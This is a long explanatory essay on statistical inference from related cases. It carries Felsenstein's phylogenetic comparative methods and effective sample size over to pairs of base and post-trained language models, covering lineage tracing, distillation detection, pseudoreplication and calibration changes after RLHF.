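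Even with a perfectly known tree, small samples can detect only strong relationships. Garland and Adolph calculated how many species a study needs for a 95% chance of finding a real correlation in a predicted direction. It needs about seven when the true correlation is 0.9, about 13 when it is 0.75, and at least 30 when it is 0.5 or lower.

### Felsenstein's doubts and his exception

Felsenstein was not very confident in the solution. It requires the full tree and its branch lengths, which biologists in 1985 seldom had. Brownian motion may also be a poor description of evolution. If two lineages meet the same weather or predators, selection may push both in the same direction, so that their changes are no longer independent. Some reviewers found the article "rather nihilistic" and asked for a simple method that did not need an accurate tree, but Felsenstein replied that he did not have one.

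The best fallback, suggested by a student, uses only pairs of close relatives, such as two seals, two whales, two bats and two deer. The pairs are chosen so that no pair's most recent common ancestor is also an ancestor of a species in another pair. For each pair, the biologist checks whether the species with more of one trait also has more of the other. If all five of five pairs agree in a direction predicted beforehand, the probability of that happening by chance is again 0.031. The arithmetic is the same as for five traits in a single pair, but the independence of the pairs is much easier to defend because it follows from a few well-established facts about the evolutionary tree. However, the method discards at least half of the data.

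Felsenstein also allowed an exception for traits that respond almost at once to the present environment. Such a trait keeps nothing of the ancestor's value, so related species count as separate cases, and a biologist could correlate the trait with the environment directly. A correlation between two such traits would still be ambiguous, because both might be responding to the same environmental factor. Felsenstein doubted that the exception applied often, and asked researchers who relied on it to state the assumption.

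### How much another relative adds

Most biologists now reach the same results by generalized least squares, which keeps the species' original values and tells the regression how closely they are related. The model is

$$Y = X\beta + \varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon\sim N(0,\sigma^2V)$$

Here Y holds the trait values, X the predictors and β the effects to estimate. The matrix V holds, for every two species, the length of history they share since the root of the tree. For the three bears, in the order of the table,

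$$V=\begin{pmatrix}5&3&0\\3&5&0\\0&0&5\end{pmatrix}$$

The polar bear and the grizzly share 3 million years of evolution after their lineage split from the black bear's, so their traits are expected to covary. An ordinary regression would set the covariance between every pair of species to zero. Generalized least squares includes the covariance from shared ancestry, and under Brownian motion it gives the same slope as independent contrasts.

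The matrix also makes it possible to calculate how much information a set of relatives contains. Ané (2008), in *Analysis of Comparative Data with Hierarchical Autocorrelation*, defined an effective sample size, the number of fully independent species that would give an equally precise estimate. If all species are at the same distance T from the root, the effective sample size for estimating the ancestor's trait value is

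$$n_e = T\,\mathbf{1}^{\top}V^{-1}\mathbf{1}$$

where **1** is a column of ones. For the bears this gives 5 × (2/8 + 1/5) = 2.25, so the three species are worth two and a quarter. Suppose a biologist discovers 98 more species that all descend directly from A, as the polar bear and the grizzly do. The sample grows from 3 species to 101, but the effective sample size rises only to 2.66.

Ané found the same pattern in real trees. For estimating the flower size of a common ancestor, 25 plant species were worth 5.54 independent ones. In a tree of 49 mammals, the figure was 6.11. Adding species can't raise this figure past a limit set by the oldest branches, because all the evidence about the ancestor comes through the few lineages that first descended from it. Choosing species well therefore matters more than collecting many, and in both trees 15 species from early branches gave nearly the maximum.

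The limit also applies to estimates of how much one lineage changed. Three of the 25 plants belong to the Rafflesiaceae, a family of parasites with gigantic flowers. The effective sample size for the jump in flower size on the branch leading to them was 2.72, so a study of these plants could reliably detect only a very large jump.

Some estimates do keep improving as species are added. If two traits both evolve by Brownian motion along the tree, the estimate of the slope between them improves at about the same rate as with independent data. Each new pair of sister species provides another observation of how the two traits change together, even if it adds almost no information about their ancestor. Whether another relative is worth measuring therefore depends on whether the biologist wants to estimate an average, the size of one shift, or a relationship between traits.

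### A single event can still mislead

Biologists still use these methods routinely. In *A Guided Tour of Phylogenetic Comparative Methods*, Cornwallis and Griffin (2024) call them important tools for learning how traits evolve and describe their pitfalls. One of the most serious is that a single large event in the past can distort a study's results even when the study corrects for relatedness.

*Rethinking phylogenetic comparative methods* (Uyeda, Zenil-Ferguson and Pennell, 2018) adds sudden jumps to Felsenstein's worst case. Two traits still evolve independently by Brownian motion in two groups of species, but both also jump on the branch leading to one of the groups. The sizes and directions of the two jumps are unrelated. The larger the jumps, the more often independent contrasts produced a significant relationship between the traits, although none existed.

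A rough calculation shows why. Suppose that 38 of the 39 contrasts have a typical size of 1 in both traits and show no relationship. The remaining contrast, between the two groups, is 8 in one trait and 6 in the other. The expected correlation is then about

$$\frac{8\times 6}{\sqrt{(38+64)(38+36)}}\approx 0.55$$

The significance threshold for 39 contrasts is 0.31. A single contrast produced the whole result, and if one of the traits had jumped in the opposite direction, the correlation would have been −0.55. Even with 40 species and a sophisticated method, the biologist is in effect comparing two cases and seeing which way they differ.

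Researchers can catch this by checking whether one contrast is far larger than the others, and many drop such outliers. Uyeda and colleagues recommend also testing the favoured explanation against a model in which a single unexplained event happened on one branch.

Uyeda and colleagues reanalysed a study of 22 lizard species. In the original analysis, the way a species escapes predators explained its proportion of fast muscle fibres much better than the way it hunts. But the data included horned lizards, which mostly eat ants and can squirt blood from around their eyes. The predator explanation was the simplest candidate that allowed muscle to change on the branch leading to horned lizards, and any other peculiarity of the group might have explained the data as well. When Uyeda and colleagues allowed for a separate shift on that branch, escape behaviour still explained part of the variation,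 so the original conclusion held with weaker support.

Traits that are either present or absent have the same problem. All mammals produce milk and have a particular set of bones in the middle ear, and no other animals have either. Each trait arose once, on the branch leading to mammals, so the biologist has one coincidence to explain, however many mammal species there are. In 2015, Maddison and FitzJohn showed that the standard test for such traits, devised by Mark Pagel, treats this pattern as evidence that the traits are linked. Boyko and Beaulieu summarize the finding in *Reducing the Biases in False Correlations Between Discrete Characters*: the test almost always reports strong evidence of correlation when single events deep in the past could explain the data.

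Uyeda and colleagues worked out the reason. Let t be the length of the branch on which both traits appeared and T the total length of all branches in the tree. If each trait arises only once, and at a random place, the chance that a given trait appears on that branch is t/T. For two unrelated traits the chance is (t/T)², and for two traits that always change together it is t/T. The test compares these two probabilities, and its statistic works out as

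$$D = 2\ln\frac{T}{t}$$

If the branch makes up a tenth of the tree's total length, D is 4.6. If the biologist adds enough distantly related species, such as fish and insects, to make the tree ten times as long, D doubles to 9.2. Each added species strengthens the apparent evidence that milk and the ear bones are linked, even though it has neither trait.

This reasoning has some merit, because finding two traits on the same branch and nowhere else would be remarkable if a biologist had picked them blindly. But biologists look for features that define a group, and such features line up on the same branch by design.

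*Evolutionary sample size and consilience in phylogenetic comparative analysis* reports that newer tests make this error less often but are still prone to it when few independent evolutionary changes have occurred. It advises researchers to design studies that include as many independent changes as possible and to look for supporting evidence in other fields, such as developmental biology.

### What has to be independent

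Uyeda and colleagues point out that regression requires independent errors, not independent data, though biologists often say that related species violate its assumptions because their data are not independent. The error is the part of each species' value that the predictors leave unexplained. Researchers estimate these errors from the residuals, the vertical distances between the points and the fitted line.

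Suppose that the thickness of a mammal's fur depends on winter temperature, plus a small deviation specific to each species. Arctic relatives will all have thick fur, so the data will cluster strongly by family. But if the deviations of two relatives are no more alike than those of two unrelated mammals, an ordinary regression of fur thickness on temperature is valid. Now suppose that one family also inherited an unusually dense undercoat. All its members will lie above the regression line, and the biologist will learn little more from ten of them than from one, so the regression needs a correction. Felsenstein's exception, for traits that respond immediately to the environment, applies when relatives share no inherited deviation. Biologists usually still need the evolutionary tree to find out whether they do.

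Residuals can't always show whether shared ancestry has distorted a regression. With only two groups of related species, a fitted line can pass close to the centre of both clusters. The slope then accounts for the whole inherited gap between the groups, and the residuals may show no sign of a problem even if the predictor had nothing to do with the gap.

The right analysis can also depend on what causes what. Uyeda and colleagues give an artificial example with birds, in which body size, migration and abundance are all correlated. A biologist wants to know how body size affects abundance but has no data on migration. If larger size makes a species more likely to migrate, and migration raises abundance, then the increase through migration is part of the effect of size. An ordinary regression includes it, and correcting for relatedness wrongly removes it. If migration instead makes species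 larger, it is a separate cause that distorts the comparison, and the correction is needed. Both causal structures can produce exactly the same data, so the biologist cannot use the data to decide which method is right.

Leroi, Rose and Lauder (1994), in *What Does the Comparative Method Reveal About Adaptation?*, had raised a related doubt about whether comparative data could separate the direct effects of natural selection from drift, selection on other traits and uncontrolled differences in the environment. Some biologists had suggested that the new methods could do this. Garland and Adolph accepted Leroi and colleagues' warning and said that even a study of many species should not stand alone as evidence of adaptation.

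### Learning from a few species anyway

In reaction to the criticism of small comparisons, some physiologists complained that journals and funding bodies had begun to reject detailed studies of two or three species out of hand, although large comparative studies also have serious limitations. Many traits are also too laborious to measure in dozens of species.

In *Using Integrative Biology to Infer Adaptation from Comparisons of Two (or a Few) Species*, Cox and Logan (2021) proposed a way to make small studies more informative. They borrowed the principle of severity from the philosophy of science, which counts a test as severe if a false hypothesis would probably fail it. Predicting that one species will have more haemoglobin than another is not a severe test, because a false hypothesis would pass half the time. Passing that test can at most double the odds that a hypothesis is true, whereas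 passing a test that a false hypothesis would pass only one time in 20 can multiply them by up to 20. Cox and Logan proposed starting with closely related species, which have fewer irrelevant differences, and combining several kinds of evidence.

Garland and Adolph had already described some of the evidence that could strengthen a small comparison. Suppose one lizard species runs faster than another and also has muscles that contract faster. This alone is weak evidence that muscle speed explains the difference in running speed, since the two species would probably differ in muscle speed anyway. The evidence is stronger if there is a known mechanism, such as faster contraction letting the legs cycle more quickly. It is stronger still if leg length and muscle mass, which could also explain the difference, are the same in both species. Experimenters can also alter a trait directly and measure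 the effect on performance, which separates the trait's effect from those of other differences between the species.

Related species can also show how large a difference to expect without any special explanation. Garland and Adolph reanalysed measurements of ringtails, small mammals of the raccoon family, from a desert population and a mountain population that probably began to diverge about 10,000 years ago. The desert ringtails used less energy at rest, although they were slightly heavier (882 grams against 829) and would therefore be expected to use slightly more. Garland and Adolph used contrasts among the ringtails' relatives to calculate how much metabolic rate normally changes for a given change in body mass. The difference between the two ringtail populations fell outside the predicted range.

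This is much better evidence than a difference between two populations alone, because it shows that the difference is unusual for the family. On its own, it does not show which population changed or that the desert was the cause. Fossils, geography and reconstructed ancestral values suggested that most of the change happened in the desert population, which is consistent with adaptation to the desert but does not prove it.

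Pairs of base and tuned models raise the same questions, because the models are related and each pair differs in many ways at once.

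## How many independent comparisons a set of model pairs contains

Twelve pairs of base and tuned models usually give far fewer than twelve independent contrasts. Felsenstein's reasoning counts changes on separate branches of a tree as separate contrasts, and each step from a base model to its tuned release is its own branch. But developers reuse recipes, data and teacher models, which makes the changes on different branches alike. The effective number of comparisons is the number of fully independent pairs that would provide the same information. Researchers need to know how the models are related to estimate it.

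### Family trees built from outputs

Developers often leave a model's ancestry undocumented, so researchers have tried to recover it from the model's behaviour. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, borrowed a measure from population genetics. Geneticists compare two populations by how common each variant of a gene, or allele, is in them. In PhyloLM, a language model takes the place of a population, a short piece of text takes the place of a gene, and the token that the model adds to the text is the allele. If P₁(a | g) is the share of the first model's samples that continue text g with token a, the similarity between two models is

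$$S=\frac{\sum_{g}\sum_{a}P_1(a\mid g)\,P_2(a\mid g)}{\sqrt{\sum_{g}\sum_{a}P_1(a\mid g)^2\;\sum_{g}\sum_{a}P_2(a\mid g)^2}}$$

and the distance is −log S. Take a single text, "I". If one model continues it with "like" and "prefer" equally often, and another does so 80% and 20% of the time, S is 0.5/√(0.5 × 0.68), or 0.86, and the distance is 0.15. Two models that never produce the same token have a similarity of zero.

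Yax and colleagues used lines from mathematics and coding test sets, cut off after 20 to 100 characters. They settled on 128 texts and sampled each 32 times, for a total of 4,096 short queries per model. When two models divide text into different tokens, PhyloLM compares the first four characters instead. A standard algorithm called neighbour joining then turns the table of distances into a tree.

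The method worked well on models whose ancestry was public. It exactly recovered the relationships among five descendants of Mistral 7B from the mathematics texts, but with the code texts it found the right branches and misplaced the root. In a larger set of 111 open and 45 closed models, the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Bloom families formed clear clusters. OPT, Pythia and Falcon were more mixed, although three different organizations had made them. Yax and colleagues point out that OPT, Pythia and one of the Falcon models were all trained on versions of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Models can therefore look related because of shared training data, even if they share no weights.

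In *LLM DNA*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared whole answers instead of single tokens. They gave 305 models the same 600 prompts, converted each answer into numbers that reflect its meaning, and compressed the results into one short vector per model. A classifier using these vectors distinguished documented pairs of related models from random pairs with 92–93% accuracy, compared with 74% for one using PhyloLM's distances. They had only 83 related and 83 random pairs, and used most of them to train the classifier. Treating models as related only if they came from the same organization gave 59% accuracy and missed two thirds of the documented relationships, which were between models from different organizations.

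Neither kind of distance shows which of two models came first. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, inferred the direction from the probabilities that models assign to training examples. Fine-tuning raises these probabilities, and the model's descendants keep part of the increase. A child model should show a clear increase over its parent on one training task and little change on the rest. In 25 small trees that the researchers had built, this method found the right parent for 74% of models with the actual training examples, and for 56% with only new examples of the same tasks. Guessing would have succeeded 12–17% of the time. Simple distances between the models' weights recovered every link, but not its direction.

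Most researchers who study released pairs can rely on the developer to say which base model each tuned model came from, but they have to infer any other connections between pairs. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) gives an exact test of whether two developers trained their models independently, but the test requires at least part of one developer's training data.

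### Models with more than one parent

A tree gives every model a single parent. DeepSeek's distilled models don't fit this, because DeepSeek trained existing Qwen and Llama models on answers from its own reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. Wu and colleagues' method places the distilled Qwen models close to other Qwen models. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traced the same kind of model to DeepSeek-R1. Both placements are correct, because the weights came from one model and the training data from another.

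Rawat and colleagues identified teachers with a subtraction much like the one researchers apply to a pair. For each candidate teacher, they measured how much more probable the candidate's answers were under the student than under an earlier version of the student. This identified the right teacher for all 19 students they had trained for the test, whereas using the student's probabilities alone failed for two of the three teachers. In a separate test, 32 training examples were enough to identify the teacher. The method also correctly identified DeepSeek-R1, from ten candidates, as the teacher of seven public models known to have trained on its outputs.

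Such traces can outlast later tuning. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) examined public models that other groups had made by further training models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Some of these groups used preference optimization or reinforcement learning. The paper's method still identified DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher in every case.

Undeclared borrowing is harder to establish. Rawat and colleagues found that the answers of QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, had become more like DeepSeek-R1's since its preview version. DeepSeek-R1 came out between the two releases, which is consistent with borrowing, but they call the evidence preliminary. If it is right, a Qwen pair and a DeepSeek pair may be less independent than they appear. A negative result would not prove independence. When the researchers removed DeepSeek-R1's reasoning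 and kept only its final answers, their method stopped identifying it at all, and many closed models hide their reasoning.

Public preference data can also link model pairs. Zephyr and Tülu 2 come from different organizations and different base models, but both were trained with DPO on UltraFeedback, a public dataset with judgements from GPT-4. A bias in those judgements could appear in both models and look like a general effect of DPO. A public reward model would create the same problem among all the models trained against it.

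Some developers and hobbyists also merge models by combining the weights of two or more. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) mapped 1.86 million models on the sharing site Hugging Face and found merges much rarer than ordinary fine-tuning. Merges are still easy to find around popular models. For example, the 143 members of the Qwen2.5-7B family in *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) include models with several parents.

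Models are most closely linked within one developer's range. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes how Mistral made a set of smaller models of different sizes, all by cutting down Mistral Small 3.1 and training them to match its outputs.

Linguists have a similar problem, since languages resemble each other through borrowing as well as descent. *Challenges of sampling and how phylogenetic comparative methods help* (Macklin-Cordes and Round, 2022) distinguishes borrowing from a shared environment, which can push unrelated languages or species in the same direction. Among models, distillation corresponds to borrowing, and popular leaderboards are a plausible shared environment, because developers who tune for the same leaderboard may arrive at similar models without exchanging anything. The paper also reports the linguist Matthew Dryer's worry that the whole world might be a single linguistic area,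 in which case no two languages are fully independent.

There are signs of this in language models. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 models to estimate unfamiliar quantities. The models' errors correlated at about 0.65 across questions, even by measures that limit the influence of extreme answers, and models of the same family were not distinguishably more alike than others. But the effective number of comparisons depends on how similar the *changes* within pairs are, not on how similar the models' errors are.

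### What subtracting the base model removes

Neighbour joining assumes that ancestors are extinct and puts every model at the tip of a branch. Yax and colleagues had to work around this because a model's ancestor is often still available. A surviving ancestor is a great advantage when comparing pairs, because a researcher can run the base model to see which traits changed, whereas biologists had to infer what the marine iguana's ancestors were like.

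The base model also serves as a baseline for its own pair. Write b for everything that pretraining and architecture contribute to a measurement. For pair j from developer i,

$$y_{\text{base}}=b_{ij},\qquad y_{\text{tuned}}=b_{ij}+\mu+d_i+e_{ij}$$

so the change is

$$\Delta_{ij}=\mu+d_i+e_{ij}$$

Here μ is the average effect of post-training across developers, dᵢ is how far this developer's recipe departs from that average, and eᵢⱼ is everything specific to the pair, including measurement error. The term b drops out. Architecture could explain a difference between two tuned models that don't share one, but its effect cancels within a pair if it is additive.

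Post-training often doesn't simply add a fixed amount to a base model's performance. If it halves a model's error rate, a weak base model with 60% errors improves by 30 points and a strong one with 20% errors improves by 10. The changes differ threefold because the base models differ, even though the recipe had the same proportional effect on both. Taking logarithms of the error rates would fix this example, but not a case in which one base model had already seen much of the tuning data and another hadn't. A researcher who looks only at the changes can't tell the two cases apart.

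The recipe term dᵢ does not cancel either, and it is the same for all of a developer's pairs. Laufer and colleagues found that models fine-tuned from the same parent resemble each other more than they resemble the parent, which means they tend to change in the same direction. The study compared the models' public descriptions, such as licences, languages and tags, so it does not show that their behaviour follows the same pattern. But we should expect a common direction when one company applies one recipe to several base models.

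### Twelve pairs from three developers

In an invented example, three developers each release four model pairs, and a researcher records how much a score changes from the base model to the tuned model in each pair.

| Developer | Changes in the four pairs | Mean change |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 12, 11, 9 | 10.5 |
| B | 6, 8, 7, 5 | 6.5 |
| C | −2, 0, −1, 1 | −0.5 |

The mean change is 5.5. To test whether it differs from zero, the researcher divides it by its standard error, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of cases. With 12 separate cases, the standard deviation is 4.89 and the standard error is 1.41, so t = 3.90. With 11 degrees of freedom, p is about 0.0025, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.4 to 8.6.

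If the researcher instead averages each developer's pairs and treats the three averages as the data, the mean is still 5.5, but the standard deviation is 5.57 and the standard error is 3.21, so t = 1.71. With 2 degrees of freedom, p is 0.23, and the interval runs from −8.3 to 19.3. The earlier result looked strong because it counted each recipe four times, an error called pseudoreplication.

The right analysis depends on the question. If the researcher only wants to know the average effect of these three recipes on models like these, the standard error should reflect the small scatter within each developer's pairs and not the differences between developers. That standard error is 0.37, so the recipes clearly raise the score on average, although C's has no detectable effect. For a claim about post-training in general, the developers are a sample of three, and one of them shows no detectable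 effect.

Linguists have seen the same pattern in real data. Languages with more speakers tend to have more speech sounds, and the relationship looks strong when all languages are plotted together. Jäger (2026), in *Computational Typology*, shows that it comes mostly from differences between continents. Within continents, the trends are weak and some are reversed.

A formula from survey research covers the cases between complete independence and complete dependence. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) sets out its main ingredients, which go back to the statistician Leslie Kish. The intraclass correlation ρ is the share of the total variance that lies between groups, here between developers. For n pairs in families of m, the effective number of comparisons is

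$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

The 12 pairs count as 12 independent comparisons when ρ is 0, 4.8 when it is 0.5, and 3 when it is 1. In the example, the variance is about 30.6 between developers and 1.7 within them, so ρ is 0.95 and the 12 pairs count as 3.1. This estimate of ρ is rough because there are only three developers, so the formula can't make the first analysis valid.

Adding pairs from the same developers barely raises the effective number of comparisons. As m grows, this number approaches the number of developers divided by ρ, which is 3.2 here. A fourth developer with four pairs would raise the effective number by about one. Ané found the same kind of limit for species.

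The value of ρ for a set of pairs depends on what the researcher measures. How often a tuned model refuses requests probably depends heavily on company policy, so ρ would be high. Gains on a mathematics test may depend more on the size of the base model, in which case ρ would be lower.

Studies that combine votes from several models have estimated how many independent votes they amount to. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models each judged whether a software package was relevant. The variance of the number of positive votes was 3.1 times what it would have been if the models had judged independently, so the five were worth about 1.6 independent models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges from seven model families were worth two independent votes. Neither result gives a value of ρ for changes within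 pairs, because subtracting the base model may remove much of what the models have in common. Still, both results are a reason not to assume that models from different brands are independent.

Ané's formula for the effective sample size can also account for links between developers, because its only input is a table of correlations, which doesn't have to come from a tree. If A and B used the same preference data, and the changes in A's pairs therefore correlated at 0.5 with those in B's, the effective number would fall from 3.1 to 2.4. Nobody knows these correlations for real developers, but a researcher can try several plausible values and see whether the conclusion holds.

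This approach fails for an influence that all the developers share. If A, B and C had all trained on GPT-4's judgements, any effect specific to those judgements would shift all 12 scores together. The shift would be included in the mean, and we could not use the data to distinguish it from a general effect of preference training. A similar problem arises in comparing species when a single event deep in their evolutionary tree affected all of them.

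### How many lineages have to agree

A sign test uses only the direction of each change, not its size. If increases and decreases are equally likely, the probability that k independent lineages all change in the same direction is 2 × 0.5ᵏ, which is the smallest two-sided p-value the test can give.

| Independent lineages, all agreeing | Smallest two-sided p |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.063 |
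| 6 | 0.031 |

A study therefore needs at least six independent lineages to reach the usual 5% threshold. Felsenstein's five pairs were enough because the biologist had predicted the direction beforehand, which halves the probability. Dryer is similarly strict about languages. He divides the world into five large areas and accepts a pattern as significant only if it holds in all of them.

A t-test can reach significance with fewer lineages if their changes are very similar. For example, averages of 5, 5.5 and 6 from three developers would give p = 0.003. That result assumes that developers' effects follow a normal distribution, which three values are too few to check. It also assumes that the three averages are independent, but shared data would also produce close agreement.

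### The missing untreated branch

Even a significant result may mean little, because almost any further training will change almost any measurement at least slightly. "No difference" is therefore the wrong hypothesis to test against. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on different amounts of mathematics data and measured how far its vector moved. It moved by 0.69 with ten examples and by only 0.80 with 10,000. With enough prompts, a researcher could probably detect a difference after either run, although neither involved preference judgements.

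Two-species comparisons have the same weakness, but both species have continued to evolve. In a model pair, only the tuned model has had further training, because the base model stays as its developer released it. The pair lacks a control branch, in which the same base model gets a similar amount of further training without preference judgements. With such controls, a researcher could test whether the tuned model changed more than the controls did, or in a different direction.

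Suppose a tuned model scores 8 points lower than its base on some measure of variety. Five control runs on ordinary example answers lower the score by 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 points. The tuned model's drop is larger than any of these, but only 3 points larger than their average. Allowing for the scatter among the controls, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 16% of the time. Garland and Adolph used the ringtails' relatives in the same way, to learn how much change was normal.

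The sign test is also weaker without a control, because it assumes that scores would be as likely to rise as to fall without preference training. If learning to answer in the style of an assistant lowers variety by itself, models from six unrelated developers could all show a drop. The researcher could then conclude that post-training lowers variety, but not that preference training does.

### Pairs that do not exist

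Researchers can only study pairs for which the developer released both models, and many developers, such as Microsoft with Phi-4, release no base model. *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024) left out Phi-4's predecessor, Phi-3, because it compared only base models without SFT and DPO. The leading closed models are also unavailable as pairs.

These gaps would matter less if they were random. But a developer may withhold a base model because it mixed tuning data into pretraining, leaving no clean base, or because the base would reveal too much about an expensive training recipe. In both cases, the missing pairs could differ systematically from the available ones. Adding more open pairs would then narrow the confidence interval around the average without correcting the bias.

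Researchers narrow the selection further. The benchmark in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) excludes models with more than 3 billion parameters and those without a documented parent, leaving 455 models. Both limits are reasonable for testing a method of tracing ancestry, but a study of tuning with the same limits would provide little evidence about large models.

The six available Qwen3 pairs may be worth little more than one independent comparison, because their tuned models share a recipe and a small set of teachers. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba post-trained six smaller models by distillation from two large ones, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B-A22B. The small models first trained on the teachers' answers. They then wrote their own answers, and further training brought their token probabilities closer to a teacher's. All six have public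 base versions, but neither teacher does, so a researcher who includes every available Qwen3 pair gets only distilled models. Any effects of preference training in those pairs came largely from the teachers, and outsiders can't measure how the teachers themselves changed from base to tuned model.

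## Calibration, em dashes and forecasts compared within one model family

Researchers sometimes draw conclusions about preference training from a single model family, which effectively gives them about one comparison. This evidence can still be useful because one pair is enough to disprove a universal claim, and a very large change is less likely than a small one to result from ordinary further training. Studies of calibration, punctuation and forecasting illustrate how much can be inferred from one family.

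### GPT-4's calibration before and after post-training

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. Of the questions it answers with 80% confidence, it should get 80% right. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, define as follows. Sort N answers into M bins by confidence, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers:

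$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{Acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{Conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here |B_m| is the number of answers in bin m. Suppose a model answers 60 questions with 90% confidence and gets 75% of them right, and answers another 40 with 60% confidence and gets 55% right. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains an early comparison of this kind, using part of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. It measured confidence as the probability the model gave to each of the answer letters A to D. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.007 for the pretrained model and 0.074 for the post-trained one, and OpenAI concluded that post-training "hurts calibration significantly". The two versions did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's ability in exams came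 mainly from pretraining.

Preference training could produce this pattern. Suppose the base model gives its top answer a probability of 70% and the only alternative 30%, and the top answer is right 70% of the time. Judges can't tell which answer is correct, but they pick the top answer 60% of the time because it sounds more familiar. With β at 0.5, ideal RLHF raises that answer's probability to 84%. The top answer is still the same and still right 70% of the time, so accuracy doesn't change, but confidence is now 14 points too high.

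Training other than RLHF could also have damaged the model's calibration. OpenAI labels the post-trained model "ppo" in its plot, so that model had been through RLHF. But OpenAI also mentions additional SFT data and a set of GPT-4 classifiers that rewarded the model for refusing or answering appropriately. The company gave no further details of its data or training method, citing competition and safety, so outsiders can't tell how much of the damage happened before PPO began. OpenAI attributed the damage to post-training, and citing the result as a finding about RLHF goes further than the company did.

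The direction of the change is even weaker evidence than in a two-species comparison, because ECE can't fall below zero and almost any further training would have raised a value of 0.007. The size of the rise is more informative, but to interpret it we would need to know how much SFT alone raises the ECE, which OpenAI didn't publish.

This one pair is enough to show that pretraining alone can leave a model almost perfectly calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and that post-training does not always preserve this calibration.

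### Which training stage does the damage

Later in 2023, Zhu and colleagues measured the effects of SFT and RLHF separately in Meta's open model LLaMA-7B. They fine-tuned it either on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers written by an OpenAI model, or on conversations written by volunteers, and then applied RLHF with PPO to the Alpaca version. They measured ECE on ordinary text, on names in Wikipedia articles and on MMLU. SFT generally made calibration worse, especially with the Alpaca data and with repeated passes through the data. PPO did not make it significantly worse, even after three passes.

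However, the experiment's design limited how much PPO could harm calibration. To save computing power, the researchers ran PPO with LoRA, which freezes the model's original weights and trains a small set of extra ones. In their own SFT runs, LoRA had damaged calibration much less than full fine-tuning. PPO also started from a model that was already miscalibrated, so the result might not hold for a well-calibrated one.

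Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested many more models and measured confidence in the meaning of an answer instead of its exact wording. For each question, they sampled 50 answers and grouped those that meant the same thing, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". They took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. They ran more than 650 evaluations on Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Google models, using trivia and mathematics questions. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, even those with fewer than a billion parameters. Many of the tuned models were poorly calibrated, and most of these were overconfident.

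They also proposed an explanation. If a model choosing between two possible answers is right only 60% of the time when it is 70% confident, lowering its confidence to 60% on those questions reduces its average loss from 0.696 to 0.673. Pretraining minimizes this loss, so it should correct this easy mistake, as long as the model can estimate its confidence before it starts writing. SFT has the same objective, so the argument applies to it too.

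A reward for correct answers creates a different incentive. If one answer has a 60% chance of being correct and the other has a 40% chance, a model that always gives the first is right 60% of the time. A model that gives them 60% and 40% of the time is right only 52% of the time. The reward therefore pushes the model towards complete confidence, unless something such as a KL penalty counteracts it. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that calibration is equivalent to having no correction of this kind left to make, but it is only a plausible assumption that pretraining finds these corrections.

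The theory also predicts that base models should lose their calibration when they reason step by step, because they can't predict their final answer before they start. They did lose it on the mathematics questions. On grade-school problems, the most common answer was almost always right but made up a much smaller share of the samples, so the base models were underconfident. A researcher who let only the tuned model reason would therefore confuse the effect of reasoning with that of post-training. Nakkiran and colleagues avoided this by comparing the base and tuned models in each answer style.

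The most direct evidence on the preference step comes from one lineage in their study. They compared the base model Mistral-7B with two checkpoints trained from it, Zephyr after SFT and Zephyr after both SFT and DPO. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, while the base and SFT models were better calibrated. This comparison separates the preference step from SFT, which was not possible with GPT-4, but it covers only one DPO run with one dataset.

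This result is compatible with the damage Zhu and colleagues found after SFT. The theory covers only questions that resemble the training data, and it assumes that training stops before the loss on new examples starts to rise. Three passes through a small set of similar, machine-written answers may well violate both conditions. Whether SFT preserves calibration can therefore depend on the pipeline.

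SFT may even repair calibration after reinforcement learning. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) also argues on theoretical grounds that SFT produces well-calibrated confidence, while PPO, DPO and a related reinforcement learning method, GRPO, cause overconfidence. It proposes correcting this with a final round of SFT on the model's own outputs. If a developer did this before a release, the base and tuned models could both be well calibrated, and comparing them would not reveal the overconfidence that the preference step had caused.

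The early reading of GPT-4 has partly held up. Many other tuned models are less well calibrated than their base models. There is now a good theoretical reason to suspect preference training, and evidence from one lineage with separate checkpoints supports that suspicion. But SFT can also worsen calibration, and we still don't know which step was responsible in GPT-4.

### Em dashes in Llama and GPT-4.1

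Many readers treat frequent em dashes as a sign of machine-written text. Freeburg (2026) suggests in *The Last Fingerprint* that models pick up the habit from markdown, the plain-text formatting used on GitHub and many other websites. In markdown, dashes mark boundaries between parts of a document. On this account, pretraining gives models a weak tendency to use dashes, and post-training strengthens or suppresses it.

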